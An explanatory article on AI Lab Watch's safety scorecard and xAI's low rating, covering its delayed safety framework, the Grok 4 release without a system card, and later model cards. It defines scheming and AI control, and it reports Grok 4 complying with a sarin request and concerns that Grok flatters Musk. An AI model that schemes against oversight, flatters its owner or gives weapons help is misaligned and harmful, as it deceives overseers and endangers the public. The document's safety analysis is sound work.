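# AI Lab Watch's rating of xAI and the company's missing safety documents

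## What AI Lab Watch is and how it scores companies

AI Lab Watch is a website where one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored AI companies on how well they were preparing for extreme risks from AI. His main worry was an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills people everywhere or leaves humanity permanently powerless. In 2025 the site covered seven companies, and xAI scored near the bottom, with 3% and later 4%.

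xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok. Musk founded it in 2023 with the aim of building an AI that he described as "truth seeking", according to Fortune (2026). His rocket company SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported.

### What outsiders have to go on

People outside an AI company cannot watch it test a model, so they depend on what it publishes. A **system card** is a report, released with a model, that describes the model's abilities, risks and the safety tests the company ran on it. xAI mostly calls it a model card.

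The most important tests for extreme risks are **dangerous capability evaluations**, which measure whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, also counts tests for influence operations and for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help. Some companies also run uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm. A worrying result should change what the company does next. Fortune (2025), in a report on xAI's Grok 4, explained that a developer may have to build extra safeguards if its model can help users create biological weapons.

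Stein-Perlman wrote in his newsletter, listed on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, that a company can establish an AI system's safety by showing either that it has no dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until about May 2025, he wrote, companies said that their models had no dangerous capabilities. That claim is only as reliable as the evaluations behind it, and readers without a system card usually have no evaluations to examine.

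A **safety framework** is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, lists information security, safeguards on released models and accountability practices among the usual contents. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, sixteen promised to do so at a Seoul summit in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve had one, including xAI. Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a framework applies to models that do not exist yet, so outsiders can hold a company to what it wrote before it knew the test results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, found that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements.

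The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control how much they disclose. It also acknowledged that it had to assume official reports were truthful. Stein-Perlman also worked from public information. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing can therefore look much like one that does not test at all.

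### From launch to last update

Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024. He had listed actions that leading AI companies could take to improve safety and evaluated some of the companies against the list. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people", and he was looking for an institution to house it. He had originally planned to get public attention for the project, but some weeks before the launch he realised he was not on track to do so. He launched it anyway, largely to find out from readers whether it was worth continuing.

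It is unclear whether this first version scored xAI. The launch post mentions only "some frontier labs". In the comments, readers argued about Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but nobody mentioned xAI. The 3% and 4% figures both come from the second version.

That version appeared in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said that he had redone the content from scratch. Lightcone designed the site. Readers could now click on a company, a category or a cell of the table to see the details behind a score. He was also building a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about companies' dangerous capability evaluations. The Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research in its own 2025 grading.

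The newsletter's last issue, on AI companies' policy advocacy, came out in September 2025, and Stein-Perlman has not maintained the site since. The site's scores date from 2025 and do not reflect anything companies have done later.

### Seven categories and their weights

The scorecard asks the same things of every company. The table follows the AI Lab Watch homepage as it stood on 13 July 2025.

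| Category | Weight | What it asks of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Run evaluations and uplift experiments to find out whether models have dangerous capabilities or are close to having them; prepare to check whether models will act well when the stakes are high |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that scheme, especially while the company is using them internally |
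| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do research on extreme risks and publish it; give outside researchers deep access to models, and mentoring |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse by customers who reach a model through a programming interface, once models can enable such harm |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and code from the most capable hacking institutions, by the time AI massively speeds up research |
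| Risk information sharing | 8% | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, with an exception for some research on making models more capable |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety is not easy |

**Scheming** here means that an AI system pretends to be aligned with the aims its developers intended while it works to get around safety measures. Stein-Perlman thought AI systems already showed signs that they would sometimes do this if they were more capable. The category does not require a company to prevent scheming. A company that cannot do so reliably can still prepare to catch some scheming models, and to use possibly scheming models in ways that limit the damage.

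Each category contains a number of narrower criteria. Stein-Perlman weighted criteria and categories alike by how important they were for safety at the time and by how much a criterion reveals about a company. The weighted score is then simple arithmetic: take the company's percentage in each category, multiply it by the category's weight, and add up the seven results. Anthropic, the leader in July 2025, had 44% in risk assessment, 3% in scheming risk prevention, 68% in boosting safety research, 12% in misuse prevention, 3% in security, 35% in information sharing and 14% in planning:

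0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 ≈ 27%

More than three quarters of that total comes from risk assessment and safety research. In scheming, misuse and security, which together make up 45% of the weight, no company scored above 12%. The companies therefore differ mostly in whether they test their models and publish their safety research, and a company that does little of either has few other ways to earn points. Corporate governance had been a category in 2024 but was no longer a separate one.

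### Is it too narrow?

The most detailed criticism of the first version came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Hendrycks began advising Musk on AI safety when Musk founded xAI in 2023, according to Fortune (2024), so he was already xAI's adviser when he commented on the scorecard in spring 2024. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page for an AI safety conference in Singapore, still listed him as an adviser in April 2025, with a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity. There is little sign that this tie shaped his comments, since the companies he thought the scorecard had treated unfairly were Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

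Hendrycks called the scoring "highly fixated on rogue AIs", meaning AI systems that escape human control. The site said it focused on extreme risks in general, but its risk assessment criteria seemed to him to put scheming ahead of biological catastrophe. He thought the site should say openly that it considered loss of control the main danger. He also objected that a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) as for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), even though outsiders can assess only the red teaming. Another objection was that companies earned points for voluntary commitments, which they can easily break. He concluded that the scorecard was "a little too quirky and not ecumenical enough" to generate social pressure.

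Stein-Perlman welcomed the criticism, though he said he disagreed with some of the facts in it. He nearly agreed with the point about social pressure. When another reader proposed a simpler version that people could share, he replied that a project built for attention would also need more widely agreeable criteria, less focus on existential risk, the backing of a credible organisation and recognised experts to do the scoring. He expected somebody else to fill that niche soon. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) appeared that December with a panel of well-known academics and nonprofit leaders as graders, and it counted AI Lab Watch among the most comprehensive related projects.

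The complaint about rogue AI still partly applies to the 2025 version, in which scheming carries almost twice the weight of misuse. This weighting barely affects the ranking, because nearly every company did badly on scheming. Six of the seven scored 2% or 3%, and Google DeepMind scored 8%. If the category were removed and the other six categories scaled up to replace it, the order would stay the same, with Anthropic at about 34%, Google DeepMind at 24%, OpenAI at 21%, and the remaining four companies between roughly 1% and 5%. The emphasis on scheming mainly lowers the scores of the top three.

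Another reader, who had given advice before the launch, thought that the site "somewhat arbitrarily" required specific countermeasures. A company could lose points for releasing a model's weights even if a careful assessment had found the release worthwhile, or for lacking safeguards that current models did not yet need. Stein-Perlman agreed but doubted that a fix would change any company's score. The 2025 categories for misuse and security cover companies' preparation for more capable models, which partly addresses the objection.

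### What does 37% mean?

When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt scorecard, he said that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw it mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the website had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would fail to convey real information. A commenter called habryka, who had worked on the design, defended the numbers as a guide for readers, who would face a huge amount of prose without the table. Readers can use very low scores, and rows in which companies differ widely, to decide where to look.

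Anders Lindström called it silly "to give a score based on guesswork". When other readers disagreed, he asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread replied.

A company with a score of 100% would have full marks on every action on Stein-Perlman's list. He says the criteria are not exhaustive, so even a perfect score would not show that a company was safe. A commenter made a similar point in 2024, that the company in first place could still cause a catastrophe. A score such as 37% means less, because it depends on how much each action counts. On the AI Lab Watch homepage, Stein-Perlman calls the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls" and adds that he endorses the words more than the numbers.

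If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have scored about 26% in July 2025, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, and the other four companies would all have stayed below 5%. The gap between the three leaders and the rest therefore does not come from Stein-Perlman's choice of weights. The weights may account for differences of a point or two among the bottom four, so those differences mean little. This recalculation does not test his judgments within each category about what to look for and how many marks a company's published evidence deserved.

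Those judgments can be hard to make, as with security. Hendrycks thought the 2024 security scores seemed to be in the wrong order, since Google has far more experience protecting its assets than Anthropic or OpenAI. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but knew of no objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture the difference, and asked for suggestions.

Companies could tell Stein-Perlman if they thought he had misjudged them. He sent them questions, and in *Questions for labs* he thanked Hatfield-Dodds for corrections and for two pieces of information that Anthropic had not made public before. He updated the site as a result. No other company had sent him substantive corrections by then.

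## What xAI scored and where the points came from

xAI's 3% in July 2025 and 4% in September put it near the bottom but not last: it was about level with Microsoft in July and a point ahead of it in September, and DeepSeek had 1% both times. No company did well. Even Anthropic, in first place, had less than a third of the available points.

The table gives every category score on AI Lab Watch as of 13 July 2025. The last two rows compare the July totals with those of 15 September.

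| | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
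| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total, 13 July 2025** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |
| **Total, 15 September 2025** | | **28%** | **20%** | **18%** | **5%** | **4%** | **3%** | **1%** |

### Three points in July

xAI's sum for July has only three terms, because the company scored zero in safety research, misuse prevention, security and planning:

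0.27 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.08 × 28 = 0.27 + 0.42 + 2.24 = 2.93%

About three quarters of that total came from risk information sharing. xAI's 28% in this category was the third-best score, close behind Anthropic and OpenAI and more than double Google DeepMind's. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored zero. The table does not show what xAI did to earn the 28%; readers had to click on the score for details.

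The other six categories carry 92% of the weight, and xAI earned 0.69 points from them. Most of that came from its 2% for scheming, the lowest score any company received in that category. If Stein-Perlman had left out information sharing and scaled up the other categories to replace it, xAI would have come last in July with less than 1%, behind DeepSeek at a little under 2%. Even with full marks for information sharing, xAI's total would have been just under 9%.

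Meta's July scores were the same as xAI's in all but two categories. Both companies scored 1% for risk assessment and 2% for scheming, and each scored 28% in one other category. Meta's 28% was for safety research, which makes up 14% of the overall score, while xAI's was for information sharing, which makes up 8%. The gap between their overall scores, 5% for Meta and 3% for xAI, therefore comes entirely from Stein-Perlman's judgment that research matters more. If all categories had equal weight, both companies would have scored about 4%.

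xAI's lead over Microsoft is even less informative. The same arithmetic gives Microsoft 2.85%, less than a tenth of a point behind xAI, and these sums can be off by a few tenths because the site rounds its category scores. DeepSeek's sum, for example, is 1.5%, although the site showed a total of 1%.

### One more point in September

By 15 September xAI had 6% for risk assessment and 1% in one of the two categories that weigh 12% each, misuse prevention and security. Its other scores had not moved:

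0.27 × 6 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.08 × 28 = 1.62 + 0.42 + 0.12 + 2.24 = 4.40%

Risk assessment accounts for 1.35 of the 1.47 points that xAI gained, probably because the company had published documents to assess. Its safety framework, the *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025), is dated 20 August, and its first model card came out at about the same time.

The gain was small because Stein-Perlman thought little of the tests. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, he called the biology and chemistry evaluations "low-effort" and noted that xAI had not said whether Grok 4 could speed up AI research. He thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran much better evaluations, and their July risk assessment scores of 29% to 44% reflect that.

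The rise also does not show how much xAI's practice changed over the summer. After the release of Grok 4 in July, Futurism reported that Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who had criticised the first scorecard, said it was "false" that the company had not run dangerous capability evaluations. If he was right, xAI may have earned some of the new points by disclosing work it had already done.

### "Nothing on safety"

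Stein-Perlman criticized xAI in July 2025, soon after it released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). He thought it plausible that Grok 4 was the most capable model available, as xAI claimed. But he wrote that xAI had run no dangerous capability evaluations, had no real safety plan and had done nothing else about existential risk. Its draft framework was unusually poor in detail compared with other companies' policies, and the update xAI had promised within three months was overdue. As far as he could tell, xAI was doing nothing on safety, and he called this "bad/shameful/blameworthy".

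This verdict is harsher than the scorecard, on which xAI then scored higher than Google DeepMind for sharing risk information. Stein-Perlman did not mention that category in the post. Apart from that category, the 3% score is close to "nothing", since xAI earned only 0.69 of the other 92 possible points.

He also explained why he had rarely criticised xAI before. He wrote that there was much less to write about xAI and Meta than about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because xAI "doesn't do things for me to write about", which he considered a result of xAI being worse. Ranking companies by how often he criticised them would therefore get the order roughly backwards. For example, one article on his site argues that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly do not support their claims. That criticism could not have applied to xAI in July, because it had published no such report. The scorecard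 avoids this problem because a company that publishes nothing earns no marks for it.

A reader of the post gave another reason to care about missing tests. A slide at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that xAI had used as much computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, as for the earlier pretraining stage. No company had claimed such a ratio before. The slide was ambiguous, and the reader thought the two stages had probably taken equal chip time, which might mean that reinforcement learning used only a fifth as many calculations as pretraining. Even so, Grok 4 could be a substantially new kind of model, and studying its safety could be unusually valuable.

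Stein-Perlman did not want safety researchers to avoid xAI. He thought it was great to work on safety at a company that was very bad at it, if the company was likely to be among the first to build very powerful AI. He thought this applied especially to "certain kinds of people", whom he did not describe. He admitted that the approach does not always work and had failed for many of OpenAI's safety staff.

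### Are frameworks and test reports the right evidence?

One person who replied to the post found it sad to judge a company's safety work by its safety framework, because other companies' frameworks seemed "pretty fake" and powerless to him. He also thought that frameworks and evaluations would tell people little new. He thought the key question was what regulation xAI was asking for, which he did not know. In his view, xAI was doing less harm than OpenAI if it was not lobbying at all, and a call for substantial regulation, which Musk had at least made in the past, would matter more than any framework.

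Stein-Perlman disagreed. He thought a leading AI company affects the chance of catastrophe mostly through how well it prepares for dangerous models, much less through its influence on regulation. He doubted that one more company could shift regulation enough to make that influence the main consideration.

He shared some of the pessimism about the documents but thought that outsiders could still learn from them, and that the signs from xAI were bad. It is a bad sign if a company declares a model safe on the basis of terrible evaluations or misreads good ones. A framework can also show how seriously a company has thought about misuse. Promising to add safeguards until a model scores low enough on a test of biological knowledge shows less thought than promising to add them and then test how hard they are to break, which is what matters if somebody is determined to misuse the model. On misalignment,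 a framework might include nothing, or it might set out techniques for containing an early model that deceives its developers. If a company gives no reason for believing its best model is safe, people have reason to doubt both its ability and its willingness to do safety work.

The framework xAI published the following month took the weaker approach to misuse. It set a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Stein-Perlman objected that this is not enough, because a user who finds one reliable way around the safeguards can use it every time.

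#### Where the two disagree

The other writer was sceptical because he was much more pessimistic about what companies can do. He believed that no action an AI company might plausibly take had any real chance of making it safe to build systems much smarter than humans, and that leading companies' safety research had contributed close to nothing on the hard parts of the problem. If that is right, it matters whether a company helps to delay such systems, but matters little whether it prepares somewhat better than another. He said a company could help by arguing for reasonable regulation and speaking openly about catastrophic risk, or by using its AI to help people coordinate on not building superhuman systems.

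Stein-Perlman called this belief a crux, meaning that his conclusion would change if he accepted it. He rejected it, so he cared about marginal differences in how well companies prepare.

The same belief led the other writer to dismiss most current safety testing. Half in jest, he said all current models were safe and all strongly superhuman future models unsafe. He argued that equally capable models were almost equally dangerous whichever company made them, so only evaluations that measured capability were useful. That objection doesn't apply to dangerous capability evaluations, which do measure capability and were among the things Stein-Perlman said xAI had failed to do.

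He also thought many frameworks were actively harmful because companies wrote them to confuse people about the risks, and that having fewer would often be better. He said none of them committed a company to stop or slow down if the risks became too high. He acknowledged that a framework can help by making the risks common knowledge, and that some evaluations and frameworks have "real teeth".

Stein-Perlman answered that he was not worried about current models either. He thought companies were probably wrong to say that their models gave no substantial help with biological weapons, and he thought their work on the question was sloppy. This mattered to him as a sign of whether a company would notice risks when warning signs appeared later, and whether it would be honest about them even when that made it look bad.

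The other writer agreed that this was the key thing to know about a company, which narrowed the dispute considerably. He still expected to learn more about a company from its regulatory advocacy than from its framework, though he was not certain. He also became slightly less pessimistic, saying that AI control was the one approach he could imagine helping. AI control means using models safely even if they may be working against their developers. But he saw no clear sign that current safety evaluations correlated with better control. He thought training models to refuse harmful requests might even hinder control, for which he would much prefer models that were simply helpful and honest.

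#### A claim that outsiders could check

In a separate discussion of Grok 4's weak safeguards, one participant raised a similar objection, arguing that a company is not negligent for leaving out measures that do nothing about existential risk: "Ignoring safety theater is not negligence." By this reasoning, it hardly matters whether Grok refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent.

xAI did not make this defence itself, which weakens it. The company said in August that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry and that its safeguards were what prevented misuse. It reported that the model answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries, even when users tried to get around the safeguards. Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that, the week after xAI published those figures, he found that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for instructions for making sarin. The model later stopped complying.

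He was unsure how to reconcile his result with xAI's figures and suggested that the company's test questions might have been unrealistic. One failed safeguard does not prove that xAI was dishonest. The episode supports his side of the argument about documents, because people could compare xAI's claims about its model with the model's behaviour, whereas before August they had no published figure to check. It also gives the sceptics some support, since a reader who trusted the model card would have formed too favourable a view.

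#### xAI by the other yardstick

xAI's record on regulation and candour is mixed. The sceptical writer thought Musk had historically been the best of the top AI companies' leaders at speaking openly about catastrophic risk. In August 2024 Musk also supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). By July 2025, however, the writer thought Musk seemed to have changed his mind about regulation. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk spoke candidly about the risk but did not urge caution. He said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it were not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

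xAI has since gone to court against another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argues that this information is a trade secret and that forcing the company to disclose it is unconstitutional, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. The law concerns training data and not catastrophic risk, so the lawsuit says little about xAI's view of safety regulation. It does count against the idea that xAI makes up for its thin safety documents by supporting transparency laws.

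The writer also thought Grok might help people coordinate through its presence on Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. But he worried that Musk was making Grok flatter him, which would damage trust in it. He could not tell whether the overall effect would be good or bad.

Lobbying is also difficult to score from outside. The writer who wanted to judge xAI by its regulatory demands did not know what they were, but anybody could see that the company had published no system card for Grok 4. Scoring companies his way would require knowing what they ask of governments in private, and Musk's public statements are a poor guide to that.

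He agreed with Stein-Perlman on one point, that a company should keep even its unimportant commitments, and wrote that xAI had "messed up pretty badly" by missing its own three-month deadline. Drew soon made a similar charge about the finished framework, reporting in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had already broken it.

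## What xAI promised, what it published and when

Before xAI set its own three-month deadline, it had already made a broader promise to two governments. In May 2024 xAI and fifteen other companies signed the **Seoul commitments**, voluntary promises about the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the companies' promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

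The companies also agreed that each framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. A company would not develop or release a model if nothing could keep the model's risks below the thresholds. It would also tell the public how it was carrying out these promises, unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

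### An eight-page draft

xAI published a draft of its Risk Management Framework in time for the Paris summit. The document itself bears no date, but xAI put 10 February 2025 in the file name. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, wrote that xAI had published the draft at the Seoul summit in February, but that summit had taken place nine months earlier.

In the draft, xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development" and that it planned to release an updated version within three months. The company released Grok 3 a week later, so the policy did not cover its newest model.

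A second file, with 20 February in its name, has almost the same text, but xAI (2025) added an exception that let Grok answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was already easy to find, for example through an internet search. xAI still called the document its first draft and repeated the three-month promise. Counting from this version would move the deadline from 10 May to 20 May, but xAI missed that date too.

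The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out on 13 May that the deadline had passed. xAI's official channels had not acknowledged missing it, according to Wiggers. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a finished framework. The final version is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after the 10 May deadline and a little over six months after the Paris summit.

### Did a draft keep the Seoul promise?

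The companies had not explicitly promised a final version, and the Seoul text allowed their approaches to change as the science developed. In March 2025 METR (2025) counted xAI among twelve companies with published safety policies, although xAI had published only the draft. The Midas Project (2025), which assessed all sixteen signatories in February, was stricter and named xAI among those that had not fully met the promise.

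The draft's contents support the stricter view. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds, but xAI gave only placeholders. Its limit for a virology test, for example, was "X% (e.g. 15%)", and xAI said it would set the real numbers in a future version. It also listed safeguards that it "may potentially utilize" and described its plans on loss of control as "not yet fully developed".

xAI also did not promise to hold back a model if it could not reduce the risks enough. It wrote that safeguards were adequate only if a model stayed within the limits, but then added that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks on a particular test. The draft's firmest commitment was for emergencies: xAI would temporarily shut down a system if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

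xAI therefore met the date with a document that left the main questions open and covered none of its existing models. If the Seoul promise meant a framework that a company was actually using, xAI was about six months late.

### The final framework and its successors

The August version applied to xAI's models in general. It replaced the draft's example limits on dangerous knowledge with two limits on behaviour: the target for restricted biology and chemistry questions, and a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Within days, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that violated the new policy, according to xAI's own documents. Stein-Perlman, who had pointed out the violation, told The Information that xAI was "trying to do so quietly".

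xAI (2025) dated the next version 30 December 2025 and renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. Two days later **SB 53**, California's law on advanced AI models, took effect, and xAI wrote that the framework complied with it. The company kept both numerical limits and took over the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Earlier versions had focused on requests that risked more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage.

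In a version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) adopted terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It added harmful manipulation to its main risk areas, promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and made evaluations a condition of public release. But the part on deciding whether a risk is acceptable contains neither of the two numerical limits. xAI mentions thresholds and risk tiers there without giving figures, which makes it harder for an outsider to show that a model has exceeded them.

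### What xAI had promised about each model

xAI had promised much less about individual models than about its framework. At Seoul the companies agreed to tell the public what their models could and could not do, and which uses were appropriate or inappropriate. They did not promise a system card by name, and they set no date by which a report had to follow a release.

In July 2023, several companies made a more specific promise to the White House that they would publish a report with every major release more powerful than the existing models. xAI did not publicly join them, as Nolan noted, so it did not break an explicit promise when it later released Grok 4 without a system card.

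That release is harder to reconcile with the rest of the Seoul text. The companies had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how they did so, but xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any account of how it had assessed the model. The exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details could justify leaving things out of a card, but they hardly explain publishing nothing, especially since xAI published a card six weeks later.

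### Grok 4 without a card

xAI had little precedent for publishing a full system card. Its short model card for Grok-1, published in November 2023, summarized technical details and included no results from dangerous capability evaluations. Grok 2 and Grok 3 had no system card. Nolan wrote that xAI had released earlier versions of Grok, like Grok 4, without publicly disclosing any safety testing. AI Lab Watch called the August 2025 card for Grok 4 the company's first, which is correct if the Grok-1 summary does not count.

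The missing card drew more attention in July 2025 because, shortly before the release, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. He objected that xAI had given no information about safety tests or dangerous capability evaluations, and said it was unclear whether the model had received any safety training. He wrote that other companies, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, usually published such information.

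Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety reporting, but argued that they at least did something to assess a model before deployment and documented what they found, while xAI "does not".

Both critics worked for competitors, and Barak said this had made him reluctant to comment. But anyone could verify their complaint about documentation by checking that there was no card.

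Hendrycks had denied the claim that xAI had not tested the model, but he gave no details of the results, and xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether it had a system card or would publish one, according to Nolan. Marks seemed less certain of the claim in another comment, where he wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

The August card makes Hendrycks's statement more plausible. xAI had clearly tested Grok 4 by 20 August, but this doesn't show how much of the testing it had done by 9 July. Even if xAI did all of it before the release, outsiders had no results to examine for six weeks afterwards.

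xAI was not silent about everything. After Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, the company explained the behaviour publicly, changed the model's instructions and posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. That helped people understand a visible fault, but it told them nothing about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

#### Were Google and OpenAI any better?

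Other leading companies had also been late that year. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing it. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Google later published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In terms of promises, these lapses were arguably worse than xAI's, because Google and OpenAI had joined the White House commitments. But xAI's lapse left the public less informed. Google and OpenAI had published safety reports on many earlier models, which gave readers at least some idea of what the companies tested for and how, while xAI had no comparable record. xAI also could not use OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1, since it was advertising Grok 4 as the best model in the world.

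### What the card revealed about biology

For users, the most important disclosure in August concerned Grok 4's abilities in biology and chemistry. According to AI Lab Watch, the model had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. For six weeks, a business building a product on Grok 4 could not learn from xAI that it might need its own filters.

xAI gave a clearer picture of these abilities in a later document. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company printed Grok 4's scores next to those of its successor and, for some tests, a human baseline. The table compares them with the example limits in the February 2025 draft.

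| Test | What it covers | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in a virology laboratory | 15% | 55% | 22% |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 65% | 87% | 61% |
| ProtocolQA | Finding out why a biology experiment failed | 50% | 76% | 79% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge related to cyberattacks | 50% | 79% | not given |
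| Cybench | Completing hacking challenges | 30% | 43% | not given |

Grok 4 exceeded the draft's example limit on all five tests. On the virology test it scored more than twice the human baseline, which in the draft came from expert virologists answering questions in their own areas. It did worse than people at interpreting figures from biology papers (29% against 77%) and at planning difficult genetic cloning (45% against 60%). Good scores on written questions are a reason to test whether a model could help somebody carry out an attack, and to have safeguards ready, although they do not prove that it could.

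The comparison does not show that xAI broke a rule, because the draft's numbers were only examples, and AI Lab Watch noted that it was unclear whether they applied to a model with or without its safeguards. But if xAI had turned those numbers into real limits in May, it would have had to explain in July why it considered Grok 4 safe to release.

The August card originally included a paragraph reporting the conclusion of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in creating a chemical or biological weapon, as did other leading models. xAI removed the paragraph on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change, and left the card's date at 20 August. Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that he did not know what had happened.

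### The cards since then

xAI has published cards much more regularly since August 2025. The file name of xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains the date 17 November, the day the company released that model, and the card refers back to one for another model, Grok 4 Fast. The timing is less clear for 2026. The table leaves out smaller and specialised models.

| Model | Release | System card | Gap |
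|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | November 2023, technical summary only | None |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | None | – |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Published, date unclear | Unclear |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Published, date unclear | Unclear |
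| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Published, date unclear | Unclear |
| Grok 4.8 | Not generally released by late November 2026 | – | – |

People could already use Grok 4.20 in xAI's web and mobile apps when the company wrote the model's card. This suggests the card came after the release, but doesn't show how long after.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5, the company's first model after it went public and bought the coding company Cursor. By then xAI was doing business as SpaceXAI. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) said that the model came without a model card, but this is weak evidence because the article seems to be machine-written. SpaceXAI now has a *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which describes the model's intended uses and warns against using it for high-stakes decisions without human oversight.

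The company announced its widest range of pre-release tests so far for Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) gives no safety results and does not mention a model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* is about 40 pages long, compared with eight for Grok 4.20, and has sections on weapons, child safety and self-harm. If the card was available on the day of the release, it is odd that the announcement did not mention it.

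SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) includes a few safety figures. For example, the model let through 3.3% of risky requests on the company's own hacking test. The announcement does not mention a card, although Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers readers to an official one.

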